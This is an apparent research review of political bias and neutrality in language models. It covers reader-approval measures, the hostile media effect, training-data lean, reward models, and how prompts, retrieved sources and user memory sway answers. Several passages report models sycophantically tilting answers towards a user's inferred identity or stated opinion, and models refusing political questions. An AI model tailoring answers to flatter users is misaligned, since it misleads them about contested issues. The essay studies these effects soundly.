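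| Abdulhai and colleagues | The essay question | The task was to argue, and people used the model as a helper |
| Kim and colleagues | The debate question | An editor had chosen the people, probably for their firm views |
| *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* | The subject and the scoring | Many editors over many years, against one model that drew on their work |

The first comes closest to a direct comparison, and in it crowdworkers tended to prefer GPT-4's corrections to the editors'. It covers only single sentences, though, where due weight hardly applies. News summaries would be a better test. Xia and colleagues found that browser tools added an ideological slant to only 2.6% of neutral articles, but nobody has asked people to summarise the same articles for comparison.

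Whether GPT-5.5 looks more balanced than human writers depends on which writers it is compared with and what they were asked to do. In the most natural version of the LessWrong test, GPT-5.5 usually included arguments from both sides. Only half of Wolfe and Britt's students mentioned the other side when they were free to read what they liked, but they were told to argue for one side and GPT-5.5 was not. GPT-5.5 does worse than the *USA Today* editorials, all of which mentioned the other side.

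The human evidence is more useful for interpreting models' failures. Most of the students who wrote one-sided essays had just read several arguments for the other side, and an instruction about how to read was enough to bring many of those arguments into the essays. The students knew the arguments but didn't think the task called for them. A model that omits a side may likewise have learned the arguments for it, so an omission is weak evidence of poor knowledge of the issue unless the model also fails when asked for both sides.

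A proper experiment would give people and models the same question, sources, word limit and instruction to be neutral. It would need one group of people who write alone and another whose work goes through an editor, since research on newspapers and Wikipedia suggests the two groups would produce quite different results. Readers from both sides of the issue could then rate the texts without knowing who or what wrote them.

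## Whether readers on both sides accept the answer

An automated neutrality score depends on where the judge places the middle. But a neutral answer has to serve people who disagree with one another, so their reactions are another test. Sanger wanted both sides to agree that a text represents them fairly, and researchers can check this by showing the same text to people on each side.

### Which party an answer seems to favour

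In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had Americans compare anonymised answers and judge their partisan slant. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgments, or 18 each.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this lean, though Republicans saw a stronger one, so the result is hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion of AI. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from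 neutral.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model wrote that the country should abolish it because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers rated it as left-leaning. A Google model that was told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

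When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, respondents found the answers less slanted and of higher quality, and said they were more likely to use the models. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans. The new answers also used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often, so some of the gain may come from cautious wording rather than a fuller account of the debate. Adding the same words to a one-sided answer would show how much of the gain comes from wording alone.

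Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later run with the major models released by late summer 2025. Respondents rated Grok the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only model without a noticeable lean. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher for quality than answers that favoured their own side. Hall infers that Americans don't want AI to echo their politics. He may be right, but the ratings of quality and slant came from the same survey, and someone who likes an answer will tend to call it both good and fair.

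Hall also found that models' ratings of slant often differ from people's, and he objects to Anthropic and OpenAI using their own models as judges. But he doesn't treat readers as judges of truth. When asked in February 2024 whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had harmed society more, Google's Gemini did not pick either. A developer should be able to see the problem with that response without surveying readers.

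### Approval from people who disagree

An answer can favour neither party and still satisfy nobody, as a refusal usually does. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* therefore asks readers whether they approve of an answer. It groups them by their position on the issue instead of by party, which makes sense because most participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others.

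The study covers 20 American disputes over values, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue, the researchers used a standard survey question to define two sides. They then lightly edited what people had written on Reddit to make ten prompts, two at each of five levels from "strongly for" to "strongly against". One prompt is "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

Each of the 200 prompts received eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and condensed the two into a balanced answer. The balanced answer first addressed the user's question, then gave each side a paragraph of the same length, and ended with the trade-offs. The "for" side came first in half of the balanced answers.

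The 7,434 participants, all from the United States, stated their own positions on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". The researchers released the resulting 208,152 ratings as a dataset called PARETO. They converted each rating to a score from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), so 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree".

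The study defines the neutral answer to a prompt in two steps, where s₁ and s₂ are an answer's average approval from the two groups:

1. Discard any answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other answer scores higher with one group and at least as high with the other group. The answers that survive form what economists call the Pareto frontier.
2. Among the survivors, choose the answer with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

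The researchers call the result "maximum equal approval". If a writer could adjust an answer in tiny steps, some answer on the frontier would please both groups equally. There could be only one such level of approval, because along the frontier one group's approval can rise only if the other's falls. It would then not matter whether one measured the gap in approval as a difference or a ratio.

With only a few answers to choose from, the rule can produce odd results. Suppose one answer scores 0.62 with both groups, and another scores 0.61 with the first group and 0.75 with the second. Neither answer scores higher with both groups, so both pass the first step, and the rule then selects the one with equal scores. Compared with the other answer, that one has 0.01 more approval from the first group but 0.13 less from the second.

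### Why Grok's equal scores fall short

The table shows average approval over the 20 issues. "On the frontier" is the share of issues where no other tested answer beat the given one, and "chosen" is the share where the full rule selected it.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
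| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |

On these averages, Grok's default answers and GPT's balanced answers have the same gap, 0.01, so they would count as equally neutral if the gap were the only test. But GPT's balanced answers score 0.08 higher with both groups, so the first step of the definition rules out Grok's.

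GPT's default answers pass that step because liberals gave them 0.72, more than they gave the balanced answers. They do worse at the second step, where the gap between liberal and conservative approval is 0.12 for the default answers and 0.01 for the balanced ones. Replacing the default answers with the balanced ones would lower liberal approval by 0.03 and raise conservative approval by 0.08.

Grok's answers are also more even on average than on individual issues. Liberals liked its answers better on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, while conservatives liked them better on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. These leans offset one another in the average, as opposite stance labels do. The other models' default answers also varied by issue, and most of the defaults did better with conservatives on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate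 speech.

In this study, Grok had almost no average lean, while Hall's respondents saw it as the most left-leaning model. The studies tested different versions of Grok and measured different things. Readers can disapprove of an answer because it is blunt or thin, whichever party it favours. Grok's low scores from both sides suggest that many readers disapproved for reasons like these.

Even the balanced answers were only moderately popular. A score of 0.68 means that the average reader was a little short of "agree", not that 68% of readers approved. Still, every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, so people who disagree about a policy can often accept the same description of the dispute.

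### What readers give up for balance

Readers preferred answers that took their own side. Conservatives rated GPT's conservative answers 0.74 and liberals rated its liberal ones 0.75, and both groups rated balanced answers about 0.06, or 8%, lower. The researchers conclude that a balanced model could attract partisan users. That is plausible, but each participant saw only one answer per issue and never had to choose between a balanced model and one that favored their side.

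On some issues approval fell much more, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* attributes these losses to readers who object to seeing the other side at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

The researchers rule out bias in the balanced answers because each side always gets a paragraph, but the arguments in those paragraphs may not be equally good. GPT 5.4 chose the arguments for both sides, and it may have picked weaker ones against abortion than opponents of abortion would have. Asking those opponents to write or select the paragraph for their side would help show whether it did.

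Charged prompts lowered approval, especially for default answers. The models may have answered these prompts worse, as OpenAI found when it tested its own models. But participants were rating replies to a stranger's question, which could itself have annoyed them. One prompt was a question about whether immigration officers could arrest a neighbour who had been speaking Spanish. A reader offended by that question might mark down any polite answer to it.

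Readers rarely disliked the balanced answers strongly. Only 4% of these answers' ratings averaged 0.25 or less over the seven statements, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided ones. Among readers who disliked a balanced answer this much, 10% complained of false balance, according to a model that sorted their comments. That is roughly 15 complaints from about 3,700 ratings of balanced answers. Because the researchers deliberately chose disputes about values, this is weak evidence about disputes of fact, where false balance does the most harm.

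### Flattery, vagueness and truth

One worry about relying on approval is that people approve of what flatters them. Readers' agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took their own side. The researchers present this as a sign that balance reduces approval only slightly, but it also means that readers found a text with only their own arguments at least as fair as one with both. This fits with *When do we care about political neutrality?*, which calls people's reactions to political bias hypocritical and notes that complaints about bias arise amid competition between groups.

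The definition requires both groups' approval, which guards against answers that flatter one side. Flattering one side lowers the other side's score, and the rule never chose a one-sided answer on any of the 20 issues. The requirement protects less against answers that flatter both sides. Opening an answer by praising both sides' sincerity might raise both scores without describing the dispute any better, and the rule would then prefer that answer to the same one without the praise. The survey's seven statements can't be used to detect this, because ratings of approval, fairness, trust and inclusion all rose and fell together, so the survey mostly measures one general attitude to the answer.

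Vague answers might benefit in the same way. Some readers do object to vagueness, since 45% of those who strongly disliked a balanced answer complained that it oversimplified, but others may like it. *The Preference for Attitude Neutrality* (Vaughan-Johnston, Fowlie and colleagues, 2025) found that some people regard neutral opinions as better in themselves, which is different from wanting to hear both sides. The strength of this preference predicted how people responded to messages that the researchers had arbitrarily labeled moderate or extreme. Readers like these might approve of an answer because it sounds moderate, and the neutral prompt in the Westwood study produced the kind of words that would appeal to them.

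*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* responds to the concern about truth by arguing that most real controversies involve values, and that disputes about facts are often disputes about which sources to trust. It also expects readers to mark an answer down if it argues their own side badly or misleads in favour of the other side, which would push answers towards the strongest fair argument for each.

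This reply works for errors that at least one side notices, but not for an invented statistic that neither side can recognise as invented, or a comforting falsehood that both sides believe. The researchers expected the whole survey to take 10 to 12 minutes, which would leave little time for checking facts. They leave the question of whether equal approval encourages accuracy to future work, so for now a developer would need to test accuracy separately.

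The researchers also reject the idea that a neutral model should never change anyone's mind, because such a model would have to withhold the most persuasive facts. They write that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people. A model could therefore meet their standard and still shift opinion in one direction.

Deciding who counts as a side is also difficult. The researchers assumed two sides per issue and gave them equal weight, so a side with 10% of the public would count as much as one with 90%. They defend this as a way to protect minorities and keep everyone using the same source of information. For new issues, they suggest finding the sides by grouping people with similar opinions. If an answer has room for k positions and n people take part, any like-minded group of at least n/k people would be guaranteed representation. With four positions and 1,000 people,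 a group would need at least 250 members. This gives a clear cut-off for fringe views, but it is based on the number of supporters rather than the evidence, so a false view with enough supporters would be included.

### Fair texts that look hostile

Of the readers who strongly disliked the balanced answers, 45% complained that they were one-sided, although every answer gave each side a paragraph of the same length. GPT's choice of arguments may explain some of these complaints, but people with strong views also tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect.

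Litovsky (2021), in *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, traces the idea to a 1985 study by Vallone, Ross and Lepper. Supporters of the two sides in the conflict between Israel and its Arab neighbours watched the same television news about the 1982 Beirut massacre. Each group thought the coverage favoured the other side and would sway a neutral viewer against its own side.

The effect is strongest among people who are deeply involved in a divisive issue, and it depends on who they think wrote the text and who will read it. In later experiments, readers saw an article as biased against their side if they believed a journalist had written it or that it would circulate nationally. The effect disappeared if they believed the author was a student or the audience was small. Partisans apparently worry about how a text will affect other people. A chatbot falls between these cases, because it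 writes for one reader at a time but has a vast number of readers.

It is less clear why partisans see a balanced text as hostile. They may remember facts that hurt their side better than facts that help it. Or they may remember the same facts as everyone else but count more of them as hostile. An experiment on genetically modified food supported the second explanation.

Litovsky tested whether closer reading helps. She gave 102 Americans a *New York Times* report about a knife attack on Israelis. With the text in front of them, they rated eight specific features, such as loaded words, omissions and the headline. They rated the article's overall fairness without the text. They saw less bias in the specific features than in the article as a whole. Those who rated overall fairness first then found more bias in the features, as if looking for support for their verdict. Because the text was available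 for only one set of questions, the experiment can't separate the effect of asking specific questions from the effect of being able to reread. Litovsky also judged for herself that the article was neutral.

This creates a problem for a definition based on approval. A fair answer will get low but equal scores if both sides are equally quick to see hostility, and the rule can still choose it. But if one side is quicker, that side will score the same answer lower, and the rule will favour an answer that concedes more to it. The averages of 0.68 and 0.69 suggest that this wasn't a general problem with the balanced answers in the PARETO data, though it could still explain part of the conservative loss on abortion.

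The two sides may disagree more about an answer when they know which model wrote it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans in the control group were more likely than Democrats to call ChatGPT biased against their party. Two treatments designed to suggest such a bias raised that share in both parties, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, similarly argue that users' ratings of a model reflect their expectations more than its performance. The approval study and the Westwood study both hid the models' names, so their ratings are a better measure of the text itself but are less useful for predicting how people will receive the same text from a company they distrust.

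### Distrust of people who declare themselves neutral

People may also be suspicious of a model that announces its neutrality, as they are of neutral people. *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* (Kelly, 2026) describes 11 studies in which Rachel Ruttan, Gabrielle Adams and Katherine DeCelles examined this suspicion. In one, 600 people read about a colleague who supported more immigration, opposed it or claimed to be neutral. They rated the neutral colleague's morality as low as that of a colleague who disagreed with them.

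The supplement to the journal article *Indifferent or Impartial?* gives detailed figures for a study in which about 900 participants each read a Facebook post about affirmative action and rated the post's author on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Author agreed with the reader | Author was neutral | Author disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 4.71 | 4.20 | 3.97 |
| Trustworthy | 4.36 | 3.89 | 3.85 |
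| Honest | 5.11 | 4.14 | 4.64 |
| Authentic | 4.91 | 3.94 | 4.44 |
| Cowardly | 2.48 | 3.39 | 3.16 |

Readers thought the neutral author less honest and less authentic than an open opponent. The gap was larger for politicians. Readers rated a neutral politician's authenticity at 3.52, compared with 4.55 for an opposing one. But in another of the studies, readers considered neutral people about as authentic as opponents and somewhat more moral.

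Silver and Shaw (2022), in *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires*, offer an explanation for why people can distrust someone who declines to take a side, based on 11 experiments with 4,383 people. In one experiment, a public figure said that an issue was "very complex" and that they could not take a side. Participants guessed the person's real opinion on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative). The average guess was +1.11 when the audience was liberal and −0.89 when it was conservative. People assumed that anyone who agreed with the audience would have said so, and therefore took silence as a sign of hidden disagreement. They did not distrust someone who seemed to hold a genuine middle view or who had nothing to gain from hiding an opinion.

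Readers' suspicion that a neutral author secretly disagrees with them doesn't fully explain why they rate the author lower. In the Facebook study, readers rated the neutral author as less moral than one who agreed with them, even after the researchers accounted for what readers thought the author privately believed. Adams told Kelly that people see neutrality as a way to play both sides. In another study, participants who imagined a dinner guest taking a neutral stance on a drug injection site also found the guest apathetic and indecisive.

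These experiments concern people, and readers may expect an opinion about immigration from a colleague but not from a chatbot. The balanced answers in the approval study followed an instruction not to take a side, and both groups still rated them well. Those answers also contained arguments, whereas the public figure in Silver and Shaw's experiment gave only a reason for not answering. A model that writes "this is a complex issue" and stops is much closer to that public figure. Readers could also easily suspect a strategic motive, since the company behind the model has customers on both sides.

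People are more forgiving of someone who leaves the conversation altogether. A Rotman School of Management article on workplace disagreements reports that participants in Ruttan and DeCelles's research rated opting out as morally on par with sharing an opinion. Readers might judge a model that refused political questions just as leniently, but those who wanted to understand the dispute would still have to look elsewhere.

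## Why answers drift to one side

A model's answers can lean to one side because of the text it learned from or its post-training. They can also lean because of the wording of the question, the documents the model reads before replying, or what it has stored about the user. The evidence about these conversational causes is much firmer, because anyone with access to a model can change a prompt and see what happens, while most developers keep their training data private.

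### Political documents in the training text

The developer of OLMo 2 published the model and all its training data, which is rare. Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, took large samples from four of the training data collections and had a Llama model label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The table's last column is calculated from their counts.

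| Collection | Stage | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Pre-training | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | Late pre-training | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
| SFT-mix | Post-training, sample answers | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 |
| DPO-mix | Post-training, preferred answers | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 |

About 94% of the Dolma sample was neutral, mostly because it wasn't about politics. In a later version of the study, the largest groups of neutral documents include casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic. A model can't learn to write a balanced answer about abortion from such text, and text it could learn this from may be as scarce in Dolma as it is among tweets and newspaper comments.

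The classifier's mistakes may understate the imbalance. When the researchers tested two newer classifiers on news articles that people had labelled, both identified only half of the left-leaning articles but around 70% of the right-leaning ones. A second check, based on where documents came from, adds little evidence. Of the documents from news outlets with a known slant, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning outlets, but 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) were left-leaning.

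Ceron and colleagues then classified where the documents labelled left or right stood on each of eight policies. Each table cell gives the shares of documents that supported the policy, opposed it or were neutral. Neutral documents include those that didn't mention the policy.

| Policy | Dolma (17,434 documents) | DPO-mix (6,712 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger welfare state | 32% / 4% / 63% | 43% / 2% / 55% |
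| Liberal society, such as minority rights | 44% / 6% / 50% | 52% / 3% / 45% |
| More environmental protection | 12% / 1% / 87% | 20% / 1% / 79% |
| Open foreign policy | 5% / 5% / 90% | 4% / 2% / 94% |
| Law and order | 11% / 16% / 73% | 6% / 7% / 88% |
| Free-market economic policy | 5% / 13% / 82% | 6% / 6% / 88% |
| Spending restraint | 2% / 7% / 92% | 1% / 3% / 96% |
| Restrictive migration policy | 3% / 7% / 90% | 2% / 6% / 93% |

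To compare documents with models, they gave each collection a score for each policy:

stance = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

On environmental protection, Dolma scores (12 − 1) ÷ (12 + 1), or about 0.85. The score excludes neutral documents, so it shows which side dominates but not how often the subject comes up.

The researchers scored the models in a similar way, using 239 statements from European websites that match voters with parties. They varied the wording and collected 2,160 answers to each statement. Across the eight policies, the models' stances correlated closely with those of the documents (0.90 on average). The clearest exception was foreign policy, where the base model (the model before post-training) was in favour although the pre-training documents were about evenly divided.

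The correlation is less informative than its size suggests, because it rests on eight points and almost any left-leaning model would match almost any left-leaning collection. In the later version, pre-training collections built for different models had nearly the same pattern of stances, with correlations of at least 0.93, so OLMo would also appear to match text it was not trained on.

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation, not a cause, though they suspect that the lean forms mainly in pre-training. A 2023 experiment by Feng and colleagues, cited in *MillStone*, provides some causal evidence, since training models on partisan text shifted what they wrote. So training text can produce a lean, and OLMo's training text leans left. Outsiders can only infer that training text explains the lean of commercial models, because they can't examine the data those models were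 trained on.

The sources also differed in kind, with much of the left-leaning text coming from the *Guardian* and HuffPost and more of the right-leaning text coming from blogs. In Dolmino, which the developer had filtered for quality, the right-leaning documents were almost entirely blog posts, and two fundamentalist Christian sites were among the most prominent sources. A model trained on this material might write a weaker case for the right than for the left even when a user asks for both. Counting documents would not reveal that problem, and adding more right-leaning blog posts would not fix it.

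### Base models and finished assistants

If post-training alone created the lean, base models would not have one. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, found roughly that pattern. Between December 2023 and January 2024, he gave each of 24 chat models 11 political questionnaires, ten times each. The models scored left of centre on most of the questionnaires, although most of them scored as centrist on one, the Nolan Test. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series did not show the same lean.

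Rozado calls the result for base models inconclusive. A base model continues text, often without answering the question, so 42% of the base models' replies were unusable, compared with 11% for the chat models. The program that interpreted the replies agreed with Rozado's own reading 93% of the time for chat models but only 56% of the time for base models. Such noise tends to pull a score towards the middle, as random answering does on the Political Compass Test, and could hide a real lean.

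With many more answers, Ceron and colleagues may have found a lean in a base model. OLMo's base model leaned in the same direction as the finished versions on most policies, but less strongly. Post-training may have strengthened the lean, or it may have made the model answer more consistently, making an existing lean easier to see. Their method can't distinguish between the two.

Other comparisons differ on how much post-training adds to the lean. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Faulborn and colleagues as evidence that base models are often relatively neutral and that post-trained models lean further left on economics and culture. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on seven questions. Post-training had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed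 the direction of the bias on several, including one about stay-at-home parenting. A uniform push to the left probably would not produce these mixed results.

Post-training also makes neutral answers more common. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) gave models politicians' posts from X and asked the models to say whether they themselves supported the post's position, opposed it, were neutral or were unsure. The table shows how often three models chose "neutral".

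| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |

Osman and colleagues think this may reflect developers' efforts to make models neutral. But when the researchers also had models reply to each post and comment on it, few neutral answers stayed neutral in all the formats.

A model can become neutral more often and still lean further when it does take a side. Osman and colleagues compared base and post-trained models on consistency but not on lean, so their figures don't show whether this happened. Most of the post-trained models they tested favoured Democrats' posts over Republicans' posts. Tone may explain part of this, because GPT-5.6 Luna opposed "partisan political accusations", among other things, and politicians' posts contain many of them.

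Post-training could unintentionally add a political lean through examples meant to teach civility. Among the documents about respectful dialogue in OLMo's DPO-mix, the classifier labelled 250 left-leaning and 5 right-leaning. The left-leaning ones recommend inclusive language and warn against stereotypes, while the right-leaning ones are mostly provocations, including an attempt to switch off the model's safeguards. A model trained on these examples could learn to associate conservative views with abuse. This is a guess based on the documents' contents. To test it, researchers would have to remove such documents, repeat the post-training and compare the two models.

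### Raters and reward models

When raters pick the better of two answers during post-training, a second model, called a reward model, often learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to write answers with high scores. In the usual formula, the scores of answers A and B determine the chance that a rater prefers A:

chance of preferring A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

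Suppose two answers about the minimum wage are equally good, so impartial raters would split evenly between them. If a leaning shared by many raters raises the left-leaning answer's share to 53%, the formula would score that answer higher by ln(0.53 ÷ 0.47), or about 0.12. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to learn a shared tilt like this. The tilt pushes ratings in the same direction each time, so it doesn't cancel out as random errors partly do.

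Adjusting the chatbot can then magnify this gap. In the standard theory, the odds that the chatbot writes one answer rather than the other are multiplied by e^(β × gap), where β measures how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. If the original odds were even and β is 10, the new odds are e^(10 × 0.12), or about 3.3 to 1. A 53 to 47 split among the raters becomes a 77 to 23 split in the answers. This value of β is only an illustration, but a tilt too small to notice among raters could become obvious in a finished model.

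That argument doesn't show that raters lean left, and the available test of reward models doesn't support the idea. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score the possible answers to 493 American survey questions, then compared the scores with the opinions of 60 groups of people. The scores most closely matched the opinions of people from the South who had less formal education, and poorly matched those of groups with more extreme political views.

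This result would be surprising if reward models had simply learned the opinions of liberal graduates. But a close match with a group doesn't mean the model learned that group's opinions, because a reward model that gave every option a similar score would resemble whichever group was most evenly divided. The models are also old, and scoring survey options is quite different from scoring essays.

Even a clear lean in a reward model may come from the language model it was built on, which had already learned from a great deal of text, rather than from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models based on either Llama or Gemma, using questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" When one developer trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data, the Llama version gave its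 highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variations of "Love".

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying models before any post-training. When they trained their own reward models on the same data, the difference was surprisingly durable. The difference is in broad values, not positions on taxes or immigration, but it makes it harder to estimate how much of the lean comes from raters, because some of what looks like their influence may come from pre-training.

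### Premises in the question

Many questions contain an assumption. For example, "Why do minimum-wage rises destroy jobs?" presupposes that they do. A model that answers the question as asked will list reasons that support this premise, so its answer will favour one side even if every sentence is defensible. "What happens to employment when the minimum wage rises?" covers the same topic without presupposing the result.

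The model has to dispute the premise of the first version before it can give a balanced answer. People do this in conversation only when they have a reason to object, and training a model to be helpful encourages it to go along with the premise. A user who gets a correction instead of an answer may also feel dismissed. Charged prompts made answers less objective in OpenAI's test and less popular in the PARETO survey, but these prompts often combine a premise like this with emotional language, so the results don't show how much the premise contributes by itself.

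Removing premises from a test is difficult. *MillStone* took its issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, whose questions include "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?" Its researchers considered such questions biased and had a model rewrite each as a neutral topic with two opposing positions. For this question, the positions were that a vegetarian diet is beneficial and that it is not.

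Even with the new wording, the five models that answered all 107 questions chose "pro" more often than "con" on 58% to 79% of the issues. Some of this may be real agreement, since the website decides which side counts as "pro", but a leftover tendency to say yes would produce the same pattern.

### Arguments in the prompt

A neutral question can still get a one-sided answer if the material that comes with it is one-sided. This matters because chatbots now often search the web and add what they find to the prompt before they reply. *MillStone* measured this effect by adding arguments written by people to the prompt and asking the model to choose between two positions. The arguments were all from one side, split three to one, or split evenly.

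The arguments a model is given can greatly change its answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers about removing historic statues show. With no arguments, it supported and opposed removal equally often. It supported removal every time when it had only arguments in favour, and opposed removal 97% of the time when it had only arguments against. Adding one opposing argument to three on the other side weakened the effect more when most of the arguments were against removal. The model then opposed removal only 59% of the time, whereas it still supported removal 93% of the time when most were in favour.

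A single argument sometimes outweighed several others. When the prompt contained only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time. When the prompt contained three arguments against and one in favour, the model opposed it 6.7% of the time. Perhaps the model already tended to favour the law, and one argument was enough to restore its usual answer. For eight of the nine models, a single argument changed the answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue.

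On 21 issues, the five fully tested models nearly always gave the same answer when they had no arguments to read. Each model had issues on which even one-sided arguments did not change its position. In a few cases, arguments moved a model in the opposite direction. For example, Llama 3.1 8B became 12 points more favourable to a ban on TikTok after reading only arguments against one.

Adding arguments to the prompt also stopped Claude Opus 4 from refusing to take a position on gun control. It refused 83% of the time when given only the question, but never when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. Whether a model takes a position can therefore depend as much on the rest of the prompt as on the topic.

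These experiments probably exaggerate the problem because they forced models to pick a side. Someone who has heard only one side and must choose will reasonably choose that one. A model with room to write could say that its sources all argue the same way, or add the missing case from what it learned in training. But *MillStone* shows that asking a neutral question does little to stop one-sided sources from swaying the answer, so a developer who wants balanced answers from a search tool also has to pay attention to what the search returns.

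### What users reveal about themselves

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In politics, it can mean agreeing with an opinion the user has stated or with one inferred from the user's identity. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately on 13 models.

One study used 450 short news items, each written with evidence for both sides of a policy dispute. In one item, investment in new renewable energy projects rose by 22% after air quality standards were tightened, while manufacturers' compliance costs rose by 12%. The models had to give an opinion on each item in up to 200 words. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine political groups, such as "Committed Conservatives". Others included a strongly worded opinion from a user with no stated identity, or combined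 a group identity with an opinion. Three model judges scored the replies from −10 (extremely left-leaning) to +10 (extremely right-leaning).

All 13 models moved towards the views they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also moved towards a stated opinion, but the models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion (a correlation of −0.76). When Kimi K2.5 knew only the user's identity, the gap between its shifts for right-wing and left-wing users was 15.8 points, compared with 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. When the models knew only the user's opinion, Llama's gap was 10.3 points, while Kimi moved away from the user's opinion. A test based only on stated opinions would have missed Kimi's sycophancy.

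The judges also recorded how the replies became one-sided. The table shows how often a reply treated one position as the only defensible one and how often it left out one side's facts or arguments.

| What the prompt revealed | Only one defensible position | One side left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Identity | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

Users' identities biased answers less visibly than their opinions did. Someone who has just argued for a policy may realise that the model is agreeing with them, but someone who only mentioned their background has less reason to suspect that it affected the answer.

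Identity and opinion together moved the replies by less than the sum of their separate effects, and usually by about as much as the stronger of the two. When they conflicted, identity sometimes had the larger effect. If a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right, relying on a stereotype of the group that the user had just contradicted.

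The experiment probably overstates how much models tailor their replies in ordinary use. The prompt asked for an opinion and included a paragraph about the user's political group, which almost invites a tailored reply. The judges' scores also matched people's ratings only moderately well (a correlation of 0.63 on 100 replies). On the other hand, each test was one message and one reply, and a long conversation gives a model more chances to adapt.

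### ChatGPT's memory before the midterms

Few people describe their politics to a chatbot, but it can collect clues over time. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT retains users' opinions and preferences through its memory and custom instructions. Some audits, such as *AI Pandering* (2026), simulate this process by having models pose as users with different politics, while researchers at Princeton used real accounts.

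The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports on 160 users in five US states with competitive Senate races. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections, a browser extension used each participant's own account to send ChatGPT questions about the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Participants told the researchers their party, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT.

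In the extension, the researchers asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off, to allow for chance variation. Two model judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) and were not told whether memory was on. The researchers then checked whether answers with and without memory differed more from each other than the two answers without memory did.

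They did, by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting recommended a candidate outright, both with memory on. Tone and cited sources did not differ substantially, so the shift seems to come mostly from what the answers emphasised.

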